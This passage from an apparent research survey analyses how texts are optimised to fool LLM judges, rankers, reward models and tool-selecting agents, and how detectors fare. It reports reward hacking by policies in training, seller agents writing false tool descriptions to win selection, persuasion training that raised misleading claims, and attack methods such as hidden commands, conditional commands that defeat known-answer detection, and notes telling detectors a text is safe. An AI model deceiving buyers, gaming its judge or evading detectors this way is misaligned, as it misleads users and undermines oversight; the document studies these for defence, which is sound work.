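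The attacks edited irrelevant passages and rejected responses step by step until they outscored the good ones. Before any defensive training, these attacks worked on the retriever, the reranker and the reward model. Those that swapped words or characters at random and kept the helpful edits succeeded in 93% to nearly 100% of cases. These rates are less informative than they seem, because the search could test 256 variants at each of 512 steps, or about 131,000 in all, and that much trial and error would beat almost any imperfect score.

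Their test of unrelated sentences comes closer to testing whether a text transfers between models, because they drew the sentences for all three models from the same pool. Adding one of these sentences raised the score of a good text in 31% of cases on the retriever, 21% on the reranker and 2% on the reward model. The three models also differ in size and architecture, so the gap may have nothing to do with their roles.

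Li and colleagues treat reward hacking, in which a model in training exploits its judge, as a separate threat from jailbreaks and prompt injection. In their account, an outside attacker tampers with the judge's prompt, often using garbled strings. A model in training controls only its response, and its text is much more probable than those strings, so filters made to catch them would miss it.

Neither distinction applies consistently to attacks on judging models. JudgeDeceiver changes only the candidate answer, so it has no more control over the judge's prompt than a chatbot in training has. BITE's edits and the descriptions in *Spoofing the Toolbox* show that outside attackers don't need improbable text. Conversely, some policies in Li and colleagues' own training runs began writing chat markers and lines that imitate a system prompt, which look a lot like injection.

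There is a better argument for a difference, and it concerns how writers find a weakness. An outside attacker can search for the string that the judge accepts most often and submit that. A model in training can only be rewarded for something it already writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, put this into a formula. If training samples *N* responses per step, a worthless pattern appears in a share *p* of them, and the judge accepts the pattern at a rate *a*, then the pattern's *exposure* is

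*N · p · a*

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step on average. A pattern that appears in 0.5% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 1.2, so the model should learn it later, if at all.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues planted 14 such patterns at different rates in a small policy's fine-tuning data and then trained it against seven judges. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy came to exploit at least one pattern. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. Exposure also predicted the first exploited pattern in all six additional runs, which had two planted patterns each. The planting was necessary because the policy rarely wrote these patterns on its own, and without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300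 steps. The result therefore helps explain which of the available loopholes a policy exploits, but provides little evidence about how often exploitation occurs in ordinary training.

The same judge can thus be fooled by one text when a vendor attacks it and by another when a chatbot is trained on its judgments. This supports Li and colleagues' practical point that tests with an attacker's strings don't predict what a policy will find. It doesn't show that the judge has two separate kinds of weakness, and the difference can fade as training goes on. In three of four runs where the policy's first pattern had the lower acceptance rate, the policy had switched by the end to the text that the judge accepted most often, much as an outside attacker would.

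### Which settings researchers have compared

Tests that span the settings would give direct evidence for a single phenomenon. Few such tests exist, and most reuse the same method across settings rather than the same text.

| Settings | What the researchers reused | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading and ranking | The same texts, within search | Tamber and Lin | Stray sentences got through on all kinds of model, inserted queries only on retrievers and rerankers |
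| Grading and training rewards | The same strings | Li and colleagues | Some transfer to one reward model, of doubtful size |
| Ranking and training rewards | The same methods and stock of sentences, in new texts | Tamber and colleagues | Searched edits worked on all, stray sentences rarely raised a reward |
| Grading, ranking, tool selection and AI feedback for training | The same method, with new strings | Shi and colleagues | Worked in every case study |
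| Résumé screening and any other setting | Nothing | None found | Unknown |

A targeted arXiv search found no study that tested the same text on tool selection, résumé screening and reward models. A single search can miss papers, but studies of résumé screening do seem not to test their texts on other tasks. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* tested its planted text only on résumés, and *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) also tested only résumés. The second paper found that rewriting a résumé without changing the candidate's competence reversed a large share of decisions, even with the most accurate models.

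Similar sentences appear in different settings. BITE told LLM judges that earlier evaluators had given an answer full marks, and Faghih and colleagues told agents that a tool had over 100,000 users. But the wording, models and measures of success differed, so these results don't show that one appeal to popularity works everywhere. Testing this directly would take little work, since the same language model can pick tools, screen résumés and grade answers.

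## When all competitors optimize their texts

In most of the tests described so far, one writer edited a text while competitors' texts stayed the same. In a real market, competitors can copy whatever works. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) points out that results for a single writer are then a poor guide to where the market will end up.

### Several attackers on one search engine

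In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) attacked commercial systems, including Microsoft's Bing Copilot and the search engine Perplexity. They set up 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news outlets, hid commands in some of them, and asked Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations. Most of their queries named the website, because pages this obscure would not appear in an ordinary search.

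A camera with a hidden command on its page got 2.5 times as many recommendations from Bing as a comparable rival. Without the command, Bing had always recommended both, so the whole advantage came from Bing recommending the rival less often. When invented cameras competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon, commands raised Bing's recommendation rate for the invented cameras from 34% to 59%, about level with the real cameras' 58%.

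The researchers then had four products compete and varied how many of their pages contained a command. A page without a command would have gained by adding one, however many of the other pages already had one. But when all four pages had one, each product got fewer recommendations than when none did. When Perplexity ran on Claude 3 Opus, the model often refused to recommend anything after reading several commands. In a similar test with tools for fetching news, Claude 3 Opus went back to a tool that didn't use an attack, or chose none.

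This is a prisoner's dilemma. Let *T* be a seller's payoff from attacking alone, *R* the payoff when nobody attacks, *P* the payoff when everybody does, and *S* the payoff from staying honest among attackers. The dilemma arises when

*T > R > P > S*

Each seller does better by attacking, whatever the others do, yet they all end up with *P* instead of *R*.

Sellers who meet repeatedly may have a reason to hold back, a possibility that Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, analyzes. In the textbook version, everyone stays honest until somebody attacks, and then everyone attacks forever. If a seller values next round's payoff at *δ* times this round's, holding back pays when

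*δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)*

With payoffs of 10 for *T*, 6 for *R* and 2 for *P*, sellers can sustain cooperation only if they value the next round at least half as much as the present one. They must also notice when a rival attacks, which is difficult if the commands are invisible on the page.

### The arithmetic of a ranked list

All four sellers could lose at once because the search engines were free to recommend fewer products. In a full ranking, somebody always comes first, so the total can't shrink.

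Suppose ten products compete, and a certain edit lets a product overtake each unedited rival ahead of it with probability *p*. If *k* sellers use the edit, each of them has on average *(10 − k)/2* unedited rivals ahead, and the expected changes in rank are

*gain with the edit = p · (10 − k)/2*

*loss without it = p · k/2*

A single seller who uses the edit gains *4.5p* places, five sellers who use it gain *2.5p* each, and ten gain nothing. But the incentive to join stays the same however many others have joined. If *k* others use the edit, a seller loses *p·k/2* places by abstaining and gains *p·(9 − k)/2* by joining, a difference of *4.5p* for any *k*. Everyone therefore has a reason to edit, and they all do extra work only to end up where they started.

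*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of competition with over 1,900 queries in six domains, from retail products to news. A language model answered each query from up to ten documents, and the researchers recorded how early it cited each one. Most rewriting styles had no clear effect even when only one writer used them. The largest gain with GPT-4o-mini came from adding a summary for the language model, which moved retail products up 0.36 places on average. No style helped significantly with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Putting a retail product first in the material GPT-4o-mini read moved it up 2.77 places, so conventional search optimization still mattered much more.

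For retail products and video games, Puerto and colleagues then increased the number of sellers using the same style from one to ten. The average gain per user fell steadily towards zero. The zero is mostly arithmetic, because ten sellers cannot all move up the same ranking. The steady decline is more informative, and it fits the formula above. A gain of 0.36 places for one user corresponds to a *p* of 0.08, which would leave 0.2 places for each of five users.

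In the formula, writers who don't optimize meanwhile slip further with each rival who does. The gains also depend on how a writer chooses the edits. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five pages compete for space in a generated answer, so an average page got a 20% share. They trained a model to read the rival pages first and then choose among 15 kinds of edit. With no rivals optimizing, the model raised a page's share to 32.6%, versus 28.0% for the best earlier method, and its advantage shrank more slowly than that of other methods as competition grew. Sellers who can afford better tools may therefore keep an advantage for a while, until their rivals get the same tools.

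### Twenty rounds of copying the winners

None of this implies that readers get worse texts. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tested that question by simulating writers who repeatedly copy whatever ranks well. Each of the 20 rounds had the same steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query.
2. A statistical model compared the top 10% with the rest on 25 features, such as length and density of citations, and picked the five that best separated them.
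3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the losing documents to match the winners on those five features, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged.

Every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

Average quality didn't steadily fall, and for retail products it rose, but resembling the winners became a weaker sign of quality. The correlation between a document's closeness to the winning profile and its quality score fell in all six domains, by 0.07 on average. When the researchers used randomly chosen targets instead of winners, the correlation hardly changed in two of three domains and fell about a third as much in the other. So copying the winners, rather than rewriting in general, seems to have caused the drop.

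The correlation was already weak, at 0.20 for web questions and 0.11 for retail products. The features that the ranker scored highly were a poor guide to quality even before anyone copied them, so copying could not make them much less informative.

### Seller agents told only to be chosen

In *Toolflation*, Tang and colleagues ran every tool on every question beforehand, so they could measure how much competition hurt buyers. They added ten Instagram tools from the same online store to the ten Amazon tools. For each platform, they wrote 360 questions by combining 30 products or accounts with 12 pieces of information, such as a price or a follower count. A tool chosen at random would have succeeded on 35% of the Instagram questions and 28% of the Amazon questions.

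The buyers were two commercial coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, a buyer picked one of the ten tools after seeing only their descriptions, which were in random order and at most 300 characters each. The first round used the vendors' own descriptions. Before each of the next 19 rounds, each tool's seller agent could rewrite that tool's description. The sellers' only instruction was to get selected more often, and each had a real output record from its own tool.

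Each market had ten sellers, all running on the same model. The combinations of five seller models, two buyers and two platforms gave 20 markets. The buyers made 166,320 choices, including those in repeat runs of two markets.

The number of claims grew in all 20 markets. The vendors' original Amazon descriptions included an average of 0.4 fields per description that the tool failed to return for most products. In the last five rounds, the average was 0.9 to 1.6 under four of the seller models and 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash also counted the claims, but a second count by Claude Opus 5 agreed closely.

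The table shows how often the two buyers chose the most capable tool, on average, and how often the tools they chose would have answered the question. Where the table gives a range, its two ends are the results for the two buyers.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Best tool's share, Amazon | Buyers' success, Amazon | Best tool's share, Instagram | Buyers' success, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vendors | 63% | 87–89% | 80% | 74–80% |
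| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 91–92% | 75% | 78–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 83–93% | 65% | 89–92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 89–94% | 43% | 90–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 87–90% | 86% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 29–31% | 16% | 40% |

Under the first four seller models, buyers lost little or nothing. In 11 of those 16 markets, their success was higher at the end than at the start, probably because a list of fields, even one with a few errors, is more useful than a vague description. The vendor of the best tool was harmed most, often losing customers to other capable tools. Its share also depended heavily on the buyer. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the seller model on Amazon, the best tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices but only 8% of Codex's.

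With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the descriptions of the most popular tools. In one Amazon round, six tools' descriptions opened with the same sentence as that of the product scraper they had copied. Buyers then had little to distinguish the tools by and chose the first one listed 61% to 79% of the time, much as the agents in Wang's study did with identical listings. Because the order was random, their choices were nearly random too. Tools that answered almost none of the questions won between 867 and 1,926 of the 7,200 choices in each of these markets, compared with at most 18 in any of the other 16 markets.

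One of these weak tools was a database of Amazon sellers' contact details, which couldn't answer any of the 360 questions. Claude Code, as the buyer, never chose it while its description was accurate. In the fourth round of rewriting, the Gemini seller began describing it as a product scraper, and Claude Code then chose it up to 53 times per round. The seller twice went back to describing a contact database, and each time Claude Code stopped choosing the tool until the false description returned. At the end of the run, the other four seller models were describing the tool as a contact database, and it had no customers.

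Tang and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding one sentence to the Gemini sellers' instructions, telling them to describe only what their tool returned. They tested this in a ten-round rerun on Amazon with Claude Code as the buyer. The table compares averages from the second half of the run under this instruction, the original one, and one that told sellers their revenue depended entirely on being selected.

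| Instruction to Gemini 3.8 Flash | Buyers' success | Claims per description that the seller's own record contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Get selected more often | 41% | 3.9 |
| The same, plus the request for accuracy | 94% | 0.8 |
| Revenue depends entirely on selection | 30% | 5.4 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the seller model, buyers succeeded 92% to 93% of the time under all three instructions. The extra sentence is easy to add, but the vendor writes the seller's instructions, and the buyer is worse off if the vendor omits it.

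### When claims are free

Tang and colleagues explain the collapse with the economic theory of *cheap talk*, which goes back to work by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982. It concerns claims that cost nothing to make and that the listener can't check. Let *r* be the share of tools that can answer a question, *h* the share of those tools that claim they can, and *w* the share of the remaining tools that make the same claim falsely. The chance that a tool making the claim can answer the question is

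*r·h / (r·h + (1 − r)·w)*

On Amazon, *r* averaged 28%. If the claim is made for every capable tool and no others, a buyer can rely on it completely. If it is also made for half of the incapable tools, the chance that a tool with the claim is capable falls to 44%. If it is made for all of them, the chance is 28%, the same as for a tool chosen at random.

According to the theory, as long as the claim influences buyers, making it wins sales, so every seller who hasn't made it has a reason to start. That incentive disappears only when capable and incapable sellers make the claim equally often, and by then it carries no information. Sellers of good tools also no longer earn anything extra for quality, the problem George Akerlof described in 1970 for used cars whose faults only the seller knows.

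The four markets with Gemini sellers fit this account well. The other 16 don't, because the descriptions there remained informative although the sellers had the same incentive. The theory describes which claims benefit sellers, and the contact database shows that false claims did benefit them, but a language model won't necessarily act on that incentive. A model trained to be honest may behave as if there were a penalty for contradicting its own evidence. The added sentence supports this explanation, since it changed the Gemini sellers' behavior without changing their incentives.

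Another possibility is that the other four models were just slower to reach the end state. Their descriptions also became less accurate, and 19 rewrites by sellers with no memory of earlier rounds may not be enough to get there.

Some features of the experiment made exaggeration more attractive than usual. None of the questions called for anything the contact database could supply, so its seller had nothing to lose by lying. Buyers started fresh with every question and never learned which tools had failed. A real store could have reviews, repeat customers or published records of what each tool returned.

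In another respect, the experiment may be too optimistic. Because all the sellers in a market used the same model, honest sellers never had to compete with sellers whose model exaggerates freely. In a mixed market, sellers could see which model wins more sales and switch to it.

### Training a model to win customers and votes

The sellers in *Toolflation* changed their texts but not their weights. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. For each of 1,024 electronics products, the model wrote competing sales pitches, and 20 simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, picked the one they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write the pitch that the majority chose. El and Zou did the same with campaign speeches, based on candidates' biographies, and with social media posts, based on news articles.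 In every prompt, they instructed the model to stay faithful to its source.

A second version of the training also taught the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two texts. Its loss was

*L = −log π(winner | source) − Σᵢ log π(commentᵢ | source, both texts)*

where *π* is the probability the model assigns to a text and the sum runs over the 20 audience members.

The Llama model trained this way won 55.9% of comparisons against the untrained Llama in sales, 54.9% in elections and 52.4% on social media. Qwen won 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%. GPT-4o then checked the texts for problems. The results for each model before and after training are below.

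| Problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist language in campaign speeches | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Figures missing from the source, campaign speeches | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Figures missing from the source, social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts, social media posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

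El and Zou mostly emphasize relative changes, such as 14% more deceptive marketing and 189% more disinformation, which make some small effects look large. The 14% is Llama's rise from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches, about three more out of 1,024. GPT-4o's three checks of the untrained Llama varied more than that, from 1.8% to 2.5%. Qwen's pitches became more misleading even though training hardly helped it sell. The increase in missing figures in Qwen's posts is much clearer, but Llama's posts improved on the same measure.

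The results also depended on the audience. The simulated customers above had short biographies. When El and Zou repeated the training with audience members defined only by traits such as age and income, populist language and misrepresentation still increased on average. Invented figures in campaign speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. Across 925 choices, 38 participants picked the trained Llama's pitches 56.2% of the time, almost the same rate as simulated customers.

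El and Zou also had the two trained versions of each model compete. Averaged over Qwen and Llama, the version that learned from comments beat an even split by only 0.2 percentage points in sales, 1.2 in elections and 1.6 on social media. Most of the advantage from training therefore disappeared once the opponent had trained too, but both trained versions still used more populist language than the untrained models.

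## Detecting manipulated text

An operator who can't stop writers from optimizing can try to find the manipulated texts and remove or demote them. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) describes a common design for LLM judges, in which a detector scores each text and flags those that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more manipulated texts but also flags more honest ones. A detection rate therefore means little without the detector's false-positive rate, the share of honest texts it flags.

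### Perplexity and keyword filters

Perplexity measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

*exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))*

A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it had 20 equally likely options. Garbled strings score far higher than ordinary prose, but a long text can hide a short garbled string because perplexity is averaged over the whole text. If 180 tokens have a perplexity of 20 and the next 20 have a perplexity of 5,000, the overall figure is only about 35. Some filters therefore calculate perplexity over short windows and use the highest value.

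In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase and colleagues compared the perplexity of each edited product description with that of the original. The three token searches raised perplexity by a factor of 1.6 to 9.0. The tree search and all the effective rewriting styles lowered it, presumably because language models wrote those texts. A perplexity filter would therefore catch the token searches, which barely changed the rankings in that benchmark, but miss the methods that worked.

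Writers can also optimize against this filter, as JudgeDeceiver does with its perplexity penalty. In the example that Shi and colleagues print, adding the penalty produces a string of mostly ordinary words instead of a jumble of word fragments, symbols and code, though the string still makes little sense. According to the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues, perplexity filters and known-answer detection missed at least 70% of JudgeDeceiver's attacks.

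Keyword filters look for promotional language. Nimase and colleagues used a list of 24 words and 54 phrases, such as "best" and "top choice". The filter flagged about 6% of the original descriptions on average, but 20% in a collection that includes news and debate articles. It caught 74% of the texts that combined all rewriting styles and only 19% of those with added statistics. The tree search's attacking model had instructions to avoid promotional words, yet 44% of its additions contained one. A writer could easily remove such words by checking the text against a list. BITE's edited answers also got past style control, another check on surface features, although BITE wasn't designed to evade it.

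### Asking a second model about the text's purpose

A language model can look for promotion that doesn't use any listed word. Nimase and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 14B whether each description was meant to influence a ranking system, and used its probability of answering "yes" as the score. They reported the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen edited text scores higher than a randomly chosen original, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC was above 0.7 for every editing method that appreciably raised a product's rank.

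A working filter needs a single threshold, however. The researchers set it so that the model flagged 6% of the original descriptions, then measured how much each method still gained. This *residual gain* is

*(1/n) · Σᵢ gᵢ · (1 − fᵢ)*

where *gᵢ* is the rank gain from edit *i*, and *fᵢ* is 1 if the filter flags that edit and 0 if it doesn't. The formula assumes that a flagged text goes back to its original wording and gains nothing. The table shows results on Llama 3.1 8B, where a gain of 1 is a move from last place to first. The last column is for a filter that flags a text if either the model or the keyword list does, with 10% of originals flagged.

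| Method | Gain, no filter | AUROC | Flagged by model | Gain left, model | Gain left, keywords | Gain left, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, Llama as attacker | 0.179 | 0.95 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Tree search, Qwen as attacker | 0.177 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| All styles combined | 0.125 | 0.91 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 0.98 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
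| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.72 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Summary for a language-model reader | 0.079 | 0.83 | 18% | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |

The two tree searches gained almost the same amount, but the filter caught 60% of the texts from one attacking model and 22% from the other. A detection rate measured on one attacking model's texts therefore poorly predicts the rate for another's.

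The AUROC of 0.88 for the second search makes the filter look much better than it is. If the scores of honest and edited texts followed two bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would correspond to catching about 54% of the edits at this threshold. The filter caught fewer, perhaps partly because of how the researchers calculated the two figures. They averaged AUROCs calculated separately for each product collection, but the filter uses one threshold for all five collections, and honest descriptions score much higher in some than in others. When they set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on four collections and applied it to the fifth, it flagged up to 43% of the honest descriptions there. The 43% came from a collection of only 30 products, but an operator would still have to recalibrate the filter for each catalog.

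Residual gain also shows whether a filter catches the most effective edits. The model flagged 31% of the combined-style edits. Flagging the same share at random would have left 69% of the gain, or about 0.086. The residual gain was 0.108, so the model mostly flagged edits that had achieved little. More than 90% of the combined-style edits that moved a product to first place passed the filter.

Using both filters helps because they catch different texts, although some of the improvement comes from flagging honest descriptions more often. Against both filters, the tree search with Qwen still gained 0.081, or about 0.7 places in a list of ten.

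Combining filters helps less if they miss the same texts. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) tested a perplexity check, an instruction filter and content moderation against four kinds of attack. The most evasive kind, generated by automated search, got past each defense 58% to 68% of the time. If the three defenses had missed texts independently, about 25% of these attacks would have passed all of them, but 42% did.

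### When most flags are wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Let *b* be the share of texts that are manipulated, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

*b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)*

Suppose a shop has 10,000 listings, 100 of them manipulated, and uses a filter that catches 60% of the manipulated listings and flags 6% of the honest ones. It flags 60 manipulated listings and 594 honest ones, so about 9% of its flags are correct. At the 22% detection rate for the other tree search, under 4% of its flags would be correct. A shop that demoted every flagged listing would harm far more honest sellers than manipulative ones.

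The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common manipulation is. If half the listings were manipulated, as might happen once sellers start copying each other, about 91% of the same filter's flags would be correct.

Detection also works better when the sign of manipulation is rare in honest text. Few honest applicants have a reason to hide text, so hidden text is a more distinctive sign than product praise, which many honest sellers write. Only about 1% of the hireEZ résumés contained hidden manipulation, yet 86% of the rule-based detector's flags were correct, because it wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of the other résumés.

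### Scoring attempts to persuade

A detector can look for specific kinds of persuasion instead of asking one general question. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng et al., 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to score each product listing or web page from 0 to 1 on five kinds: appeals to authority, popularity, urgency, comparisons with rivals, and a story that leads to a recommendation. The instructions give examples of honest and manipulative uses of each, so an ordinary certification should score low and many endorsements together should score high.

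The overall score is a weighted average of the five or, if this is higher, a value based only on the highest score *m*:

*0.5 + 0.6 · (m − 0.65), if m is at least 0.65*

The detector's threshold is 0.55. A top score of 0.7 gives 0.53, which is below the threshold, and 0.8 gives 0.59, which is above it. The model scores in steps of 0.1, so in practice the detector flags any text that scores at least 0.8 on one kind of persuasion. SCI-Defense moves flagged texts to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason.

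The researchers tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 texts from an attack called CORE, which rewrites an addition up to five times until the target ranks first. Half were step-by-step arguments for the target, and half were invented reviews. SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of the arguments and 96.2% of the reviews, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had moved their target into the top three. In the shop with 100 manipulated listings, if it caught 93 of them, about 44% of its flags would be correct.

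These attacks were easy to spot, though. A filter that flagged any text longer than 3,437 characters caught 87% of the arguments and 80% of the reviews, with a similar false-positive rate. The persuasion scores reflect more than length, because they still separated attacks from honest texts of the same length. But SCI-Defense did much worse on web pages than on products, catching 50% of the arguments and 77% of the reviews. The same model also wrote the attacks, ranked the texts and scored them, which could have made detection easier. A check with GPT-4o as the scorer gave similar results on products, but both models come from OpenAI.

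SCI-Defense missed most texts that raised their rank without an obvious argument. It flagged 70% of descriptions with invented quotations, but only 2% to 3% of those with an authoritative tone or added statistics. In *GEO-BENCH*, by contrast, the second model flagged most descriptions with added statistics. The two studies differed in their models, thresholds and questions. Added statistics fit *GEO-BENCH*'s general question about influencing a ranking better than they fit any of SCI-Defense's five kinds of persuasion. SCI-Defense also caught only one of 120 texts that listed every conceivable use for a product, a tactic that improved the product's rank in 17.5% of cases.

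An earlier version of SCI-Defense also measured how similar each candidate was to its rivals, but it caught only 81% of the arguments and 71% of the reviews. Most manipulated texts weren't unusually similar to their rivals, so the measure lowered their overall scores. Yu and colleagues removed it after a first run on the test data, so the final results could be slightly too high, although separate validation data also favored removing it. Similarity might be more useful in a market like the one with Gemini sellers, where several tools copied the leader's description, but it wouldn't show which seller wrote the description first.

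### Tests with a known answer

Known-answer detection flags a text if the detecting model fails to repeat a secret key after reading it, which suggests that the model obeyed a command in the text instead. The method failed against ToolHijacker. It is also unsuited to detecting data injection, such as an invented degree, or manipulation through style, such as a boast, because neither gives the model a competing command.

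An ordinary language model makes many mistakes of both kinds in this role. *DataSentinel* (2025) therefore fine-tunes the detecting model to be more vulnerable to commands, so it is more likely to drop the key when it reads one. It also trains the model against attacks that adapt to the detector. Too much vulnerability can also be a problem, which may be why DataSentinel flagged nearly every résumé in the hireEZ test.

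*Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection* (2025) proposes a similar test for graders, to catch answers written to win approval whatever the correct answer is. The judge grades each answer twice, against the true reference answer and against a deliberately false one. An honest answer shouldn't match both, so the system flags any answer the judge accepts both times.

This test may not catch the empty responses that Zhao and colleagues found. If a judge accepts an empty response because the judge's own solution matches the reference, it would reject the same response when given a false reference. The result would be one acceptance and one rejection, the same as for a correct answer.

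### Hidden commands and visible ones

Hiding a command makes it easier for software to find, because software can detect the concealment itself. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) presents a résumé filter that looks for concealment, such as white text or invisible characters, and for wording addressed to the screening system. Of the 104 synthetic documents in the test set, 32 were clean and 72 contained commands, half in standard wording and half in paraphrases written to evade the filter.

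The filter caught all the standard commands and 89% of the paraphrases. The four it missed were all visible on the page. Barach calls this a dilemma for the applicant, because the concealment check can catch a hidden command, and any recruiter who reads the résumé can see a visible one.

This argument holds only if somebody reads the page, and an employer may have bought the software to avoid reading it. It also doesn't apply to a false qualification in ordinary text, because a recruiter expects to see qualifications there. The filter flagged none of the 32 clean documents, but with so few documents, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 9%.

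Barach also reports that enclosing the résumé in a marked data block stopped every attack, even without the filter. This result follows from the setup, because the screener was a simple program instead of a language model, and it was written to follow commands outside the block and ignore those inside.

### Demoting suspect sources

An operator can also train the ranker to place manipulated texts lower, without separately deciding which ones to flag. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) does this for search systems that write an answer from several web pages. Its system, GEO Defender, adapts a small reranker using training examples that each contain an original page, a version rewritten by a GEO method, and another honest page on the same topic.

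Let *π₀(d)* be the share of the ranking score that page *d* gets from the original reranker and *π(d)* its share after training. The change is

*r(d) = log(π(d) / π₀(d))*

and training reduces the loss

*−log σ(β · [r(honest page) − r(rewritten page)])*

where *σ* is the logistic function and *β* sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the reranker promotes honest pages relative to rewritten ones. A further term keeps the changes for the two honest pages similar, so that their order stays roughly as it was.

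The language model that writes the answer then receives the five highest-ranked of ten pages. Its prompt includes advice on which sources to trust. Another model wrote this advice by comparing answers that relied on rewritten pages with answers that avoided them.

The tests covered 616 cases, seven GEO methods and five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. An attack counted as successful if the answer used the rewritten page as a source. GEO Defender lowered the average success rate from 50.3% to 6.2%, while a perplexity filter lowered it only to 50.0%. The rate also fell substantially for the four GEO methods absent from the training examples. Use of honest sources, measured against answers from unmanipulated search results, rose from 88% to 94%.

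On GPT-5.5, the reranker and the advice each lowered the attack success rate from 45% to 10% when used alone. Use of honest sources was 99% with the reranker but fell to 78% with the advice.

The 6.2% figure may mean the reranker demotes pages too much. Li and colleagues describe the rewritten pages as faithful to the originals, and an unaltered page would also be cited some of the time, since half of the candidates reach the model. The main results don't include how often that would happen, so it's unclear how much of the original 50.3% came from manipulation. Every page the reranker learned to demote was an automated rewrite, so it may also demote honest pages whose owners used a language model to improve the wording.

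### Writers who adapt to the detector

Most of these tests used attacks written without knowledge of the detector. A writer who can see the detector's score can optimize the text for that too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) did this with three commercial or public injection detectors, and more than 90% of the attacks succeeded.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) defeated known-answer detection with a conditional command that makes the detecting model return the secret key, so the text appears clean.

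A detector that is itself a language model can be swayed by messages addressed to it, because it tends to follow instructions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) added a note to malicious texts telling the detector that they were safe. The note backfired on two simpler classifiers, which each caught over 100 more attacks because the note resembled a prompt injection. Without the note, the language model was the most accurate detector of direct attacks.

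The table lists how far each test allowed for a writer who adapts.

| Study | Detector | How the writer adapted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | Three injection detectors | Search guided by the detector's score | Over 90% of attacks succeeded |
| *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* | Known-answer detection | Conditional command | The detector classed the text as clean |
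| *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) | Classifier that reads a model's internal activity | Token search against that classifier | Detection fell from 100% to 48% |
| Barach | Filter for hidden text and commands | Paraphrases written to avoid known wording | Detection fell from 100% to 89% |
| Yu and colleagues | Persuasion scores | Additions cut to evade a length check | Most successful attacks passed, but fewer succeeded |
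| Nimase and colleagues | Perplexity, keywords, second model | None | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | Trained reranker and written advice | None, only unfamiliar GEO methods | Not tested |

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, the string that evaded the internal classifier only lowered a separate text classifier's detection rate from 62.5% to 60%. This supports using different kinds of detector together, but the search for the string targeted only the internal classifier. A writer who knew about both detectors could include both scores in the search.

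Evading a detector can also weaken the attack. When Yu and colleagues shortened the CORE additions so that the texts were no longer than honest ones, the share of targets in the top three fell from 51% to between 17.5% and 19%. SCI-Defense then lowered that share only to between 15% and 19%, because the attacks that still worked contained too little persuasion to reach its threshold.

Many writers can't see a detector's score, but a seller can notice a sudden fall in rank and try another version. If a filter catches 60% of new versions and the attempts are independent, a seller who tries five has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. SCI-Defense records a reason for each flag, which could help an honest seller appeal but would also show a manipulative one which kind of persuasion to tone down.

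## Training judging models to resist

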